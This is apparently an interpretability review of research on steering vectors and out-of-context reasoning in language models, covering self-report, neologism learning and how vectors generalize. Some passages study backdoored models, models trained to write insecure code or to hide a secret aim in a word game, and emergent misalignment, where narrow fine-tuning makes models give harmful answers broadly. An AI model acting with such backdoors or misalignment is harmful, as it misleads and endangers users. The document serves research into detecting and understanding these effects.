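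Some information about the trigger may already have reached the last token before the layer where the vector is added, and an MLP block could then combine it with the vector without any further change in attention. The patching result suggests that this route is not enough by itself. Applying the same patch to the vector from the plain risk task would be a useful control. If that vector still worked with the original queries restored while the backdoor vector failed, the difference would most likely be because the backdoor behaviour depends on attending to the trigger.

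## What the vectors show about the model's representations

Training optimized the 3x + 2 vector only for correct outputs, but the steered model could also pick out the function's definition. To explain this, Wang and colleagues suggest a "fuzzy hypothesis", in which the original model already represents the concept and many of its circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation) use that representation. Training would then only have to find a vector that activates the representation. That would change the behavior of every circuit that uses it, including circuits that the training data never exercised.

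In an early experiment on the risk task, the researchers looked for signs that the model uses the same representation to make choices and to describe itself. They took the natural safety vector from layer 22, which they had extracted from a LoRA adapter, and added it at each of the 48 layers in turn, at many strengths. They measured its effect on four sets of ten questions. One set was about the model's own character, and another contained the same questions without the word "you". The other two offered a choice between a risky and a safe option, one in the training format and the other in a different format. The vector worked at roughly the same layers on all four sets. A single shared representation would produce this pattern, but so would two separate circuits at a similar depth.

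### Reading the vectors as words

If a vector activates a concept, we may be able to identify the concept from the vector. A language model's last step multiplies the final activations by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The more closely the activations align with a token's row, the higher that token's score. The logit lens, introduced by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, applies this matrix to a vector from the middle of the model and skips the remaining layers. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the vector would make most likely if no later layer changed it.

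Eight of the top ten tokens for the natural safety vector at layer 22 relate to reduction or caution, including "lowering", "reductions", "cautious" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. The other two are "clarinet" and a Hindi word for "if". In an early run, the tokens at the opposite end of the ranking included "thrills" and "exhilarating". Wang and colleagues checked the top ten tokens by hand for the risky and safe vectors of layers 20 to 29. The share of related words fell at roughly the same layers as the adapters' accuracy.

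The scores are tiny, with cosine similarities of at most 0.08. Gemma 3 has about 262,000 tokens. If their rows pointed in random directions, their similarities to any given vector of 3,840 entries would have a standard deviation of 1/√3840, or about 0.016. The largest would be about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, or 0.07. The size of the scores is therefore hardly evidence of anything, but chance doesn't explain why eight of the ten words have related meanings.

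The natural vector for Tokyo looks much more like chance. Its top score is 0.072, and its top tokens include "teger", "URI" and "engender", with nothing about Japan or cities. The learned safety vector falls in between. In the early run, only one of its top ten tokens, a Chinese word for "reduce", was clearly relevant. The others included "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC". Over the wider range of layers, the learned vectors had many readable tokens, though fewer than the natural ones.

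The Tokyo result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. The risk vector is added just before the answer and can change it directly by favouring certain words. A vector for Tokyo added at layer 15 passes through 33 more layers, which must be able to use it to work out distances. It can serve that purpose without resembling the unembedding row for the word "Tokyo".

### Many vectors with the same effect

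For a codename there is an obvious vector to try, the activation for the real concept minus the activation for the codename. Adding this naive steering vector to the codename's activation simply gives the activation for the real concept:

h(City 12345) + [h(London) − h(City 12345)] = h(London)

Wang and colleagues averaged the real concept's activation over many uses before subtracting. In early layers, the naive vector did well on the test questions.

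The learned vectors had very low cosine similarity to the naive ones, although the two would point the same way if each concept had one fixed direction and training recovered it. On Functions, a learned vector was no closer to the naive vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs on the same function with different random seeds also produced vectors with low similarity to one another. On the risk task, the learned and natural safety vectors had a similarity of about 0.5 in the early run, which is far above chance in 3,840 dimensions but still corresponds to an angle of about 60 degrees.

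Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain how such different vectors can do the same thing. With J again standing for the later layers' sensitivities, a small steering vector v changes the output by approximately Jv. Suppose there is another vector n to which the output is insensitive, so that Jn = 0. Then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

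and v + n steers the model just as v does. If n is perpendicular to v and twice as long, the similarity between v and v + n is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Two training runs that found the same useful v, but each with its own inert part of that length, would end up with a similarity of only 0.2 if the inert parts were perpendicular to each other.

Training is unlikely to remove the inert part of a random starting vector, because the loss has no gradient along it and Wang and colleagues used no weight decay.

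Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models towards traits such as formality and politeness, then added random vectors perpendicular to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers found almost no difference in the trait, with an average standardized difference of 0.12 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B, where anything below 0.2 counts as negligible. But for formality in Qwen, the added vectors shifted the next-token scores by 40.9 units, almost as much as the steering vector itself (43.7). The vectors were therefore equivalent only on the trait that the classifier measured. An OOCR test is also narrow, so two vectors can both pass it and still differ in other effects.

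In a more extreme case, a search in the small model Qwen1.5 1.8B started from a vector at layer 8 that made the model write code. The goal was to find other vectors that reproduced its effect on layer 16, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Several hundred of the vectors found also made the model write code. However, they had to be much longer than the original and stopped working when shortened to its length, so they may not resemble anything the model produces by itself.

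The similarity between seeds might be low because the vectors share one useful component and differ in the rest, or because they are different active directions that later layers turn into the same representation. Gröger and colleagues, who trained one constant vector per layer, have evidence for a shared component. Their solutions for the same behaviour also differed between seeds, with a similarity as low as 0.13 in one model. But when they tested points on the straight line between two solutions, the weakest point kept a median of 99% of the behaviour.

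They also trained three solutions for the same trait on separate sets of eight examples. The average of the three kept 59% of the effect of training on the full data, compared with 47% for a single solution. This would be expected if averaging cancels what is specific to each set. Averaging made no difference for simple transformations of the input, such as copying it. Averaging the five vectors for one function would be an easy way to test whether it helps with OOCR.

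The evidence counts against the idea that each concept has one fixed direction that every successful method must find. It is still compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only a representation in the later layers that many different added vectors can activate. But the evidence also means that a learned vector is a poor guide to the model's own representation.

### A new word that the model can define

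Training a new word is similar to training a vector at a codename. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the word before the first layer. The training prompts asked for the kind of answer the new word named, and the example answers all shared a property, such as being one sentence long, flattering or wrong. Across seven such properties, using the trained word closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the examples.

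No training example described the word, but the model could often explain it. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Explaining a word is a harder test than the multiple-choice questions on Functions.

A model can make up a plausible definition, so Hewitt and colleagues tested the definitions by putting them into the prompt in place of the word and measuring the behaviour again. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, condense Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into one description. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. Single-word synonyms closed much less, 25% for the most common synonym and 39% for the best.

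Some synonyms worked even though a human reader would not expect them to. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median reply from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

Other odd synonyms probably come from the embeddings' starting values. Each embedding began as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, and for four of the properties that word was "single". For one of these, frequent use of the word "like", Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which closed at most 5% of the gap. These synonyms apparently describe the starting word, because much of its embedding survived training. A steering vector could likewise keep parts of its random starting point.

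These results support the claim that many circuits use the same representation. Training optimized the embedding only for its effect on the style of answers, but the circuits that define words could also use it.

### Other models and tasks

Bozoukov and colleagues tested self-report in three models. They trained Gemma 2 9B to make risky choices, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B to write insecure code, and Gemma 2 27B to play a word game. In the game, the model tries to get another player to say a secret word ("ring" or "spring") without saying it or giving away the aim. The researchers asked the models questions such as whether their code is secure or which word they want the user to say. Each score is the share of answers that the researchers classed as self-aware.

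| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 LoRA, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Directly trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The directly trained vector matched or beat the one-layer adapter on every task. The extracted vector did slightly worse, as it had on 3x + 2, on every task but the first. But on the word game, every one-layer method did worse than LoRA applied to all layers. A single vector may miss part of what fine-tuning does on more complicated tasks.

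Wang and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, separately on risky choices and insecure code and compared the resulting vectors. The similarities ranged from -0.27 to 0.19, but vectors for the same function can also have low similarity, so steering tests give better evidence of whether the two tasks use different representations. Vectors from the risk task produced self-aware answers about code at most 22% of the time, and vectors from the code task produced self-aware answers about risk at most 11% of the time. Removing the code directions from the risk vectors left their score at 0.92 or higher. The vectors therefore seem to be specific to their subject rather than to switch on a general capacity for self-awareness. This is what one would expect if the model describes itself as risky because a representation of risk is active.

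Emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, is harder to reproduce with a single vector. Two researchers applied the extraction method to this effect in Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, training adapters on one layer at a time. Adapters on layers 21 and 41 each made the model clearly misaligned, but the vectors extracted from them only partly reproduced this. To get a similar level of misalignment, the researchers had to multiply the vectors by 20 to 150, depending on the layer, which made the model's answers less coherent than they were with the adapter. They concluded that one vector at one layer doesn't capture the whole effect. However, they never trained a vector directly, so the extraction method may explain part of the gap.

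The broadest test comes from Gröger and colleagues, who studied ordinary LoRA adapters on all layers in 18 models and 26 benchmarks. If z(x) is what an adapted matrix receives for input x, and μ is its average over many inputs, then what the adapter adds splits exactly into two parts:

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second averages to zero. On 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, this shared part alone kept 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Removing it left 61%, so the two parts are largely interchangeable on these tasks. On nine behaviours, such as answering in French or like a pirate, the shared part alone kept 86% of the improvement, and removing it reduced the improvement much more than on the 17 tasks.

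Constant vectors trained from scratch matched LoRA on the 17 tasks. Their average accuracy was 0.746, compared with 0.745 for LoRA and 0.620 without training. This extends the steering-vector result from one layer of one model to adapters on every layer. But these benchmarks mostly test models on new examples of what they were trained to do, so the result is about adaptation in general rather than OOCR.

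Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the capacity has to exist first. They took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from different stages of its original training and tried to make each one answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of training, LoRA worked for at least 40 of them, but constant vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, constant vectors worked for 38 to 41. Over the same interval, the number for which the shared part of the LoRA adapter worked alone rose from none to at least 37. Constant vectors were thus enough for most of the writing systems only once the model had learned more from its general training data, as the hypothesis predicts.

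In another experiment, however, constant vectors also stored new information, up to about 200 entries of a random lookup table, so high accuracy on the training task doesn't prove that the model already had the concept. This matters for Functions, where each function has only 198 possible inputs, though Wang and colleagues used a vector at one layer for that task rather than at every layer. The stored information barely generalized. After training on 8 of a table's 26 keys, the vectors gave the right answer for 28% of prompts with those keys and 0.1% of prompts with the others. A stored table of outputs wouldn't let a model recognize the definition of 3x + 2 either, so the OOCR test is better evidence for an existing representation than training accuracy is.

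### Why training finds the general solution

The hypothesis explains why a vector that activates a general concept would produce OOCR, but not why training finds that vector rather than one that only improves the training answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that understanding OOCR may depend on knowing when gradient descent finds simple, general representations.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this question for emergent misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this paper and the steering-vector experiments. The researchers fine-tuned models on datasets such as subtly wrong medical advice, and the models became broadly misaligned. A model can instead learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally, but ordinary training didn't produce this narrow solution, even when the researchers mixed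 in good advice on other subjects. To get it, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine.

They then compared the two solutions and found that the general one reduced the training loss more for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, in that random disturbances to it raised the training loss less. And it influenced the model's predictions for ordinary pre-training text more, which suggests the model already used the general concept widely. Gradient descent starts from little or no change and moves in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest, so it makes sense that it would reach the more efficient solution first.

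Soligo and colleagues also found similar directions in different misaligned models. Vectors extracted from models trained on different datasets had a similarity above 0.8, far higher than the similarity between vectors that Wang and colleagues trained with different seeds. The difference in method probably explains much of this gap. Soligo and colleagues subtracted the average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, so their vectors measure a difference in the model's own activations. A vector trained by gradient descent can also contain parts that don't matter.

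Two other studies help assess this explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None achieved better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss, which is consistent with the narrow solution being harder to reach. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile. Differences in answer length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples. The paper also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment.

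Soligo and colleagues note that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a model will generalize. The OOCR results are also a reason for caution, because Wang and colleagues did not get a solution that generalized when they used LoRA on all layers for Functions, or when they trained the risk backdoor by any method.

The same comparison could be run on 3x + 2. One could train a second vector with a penalty for changing the model's answers to questions about the function's definition, so that it learned only the outputs. If that vector had to be longer to reach the same training loss, the ordinary vector's efficiency would help explain why it generalizes.
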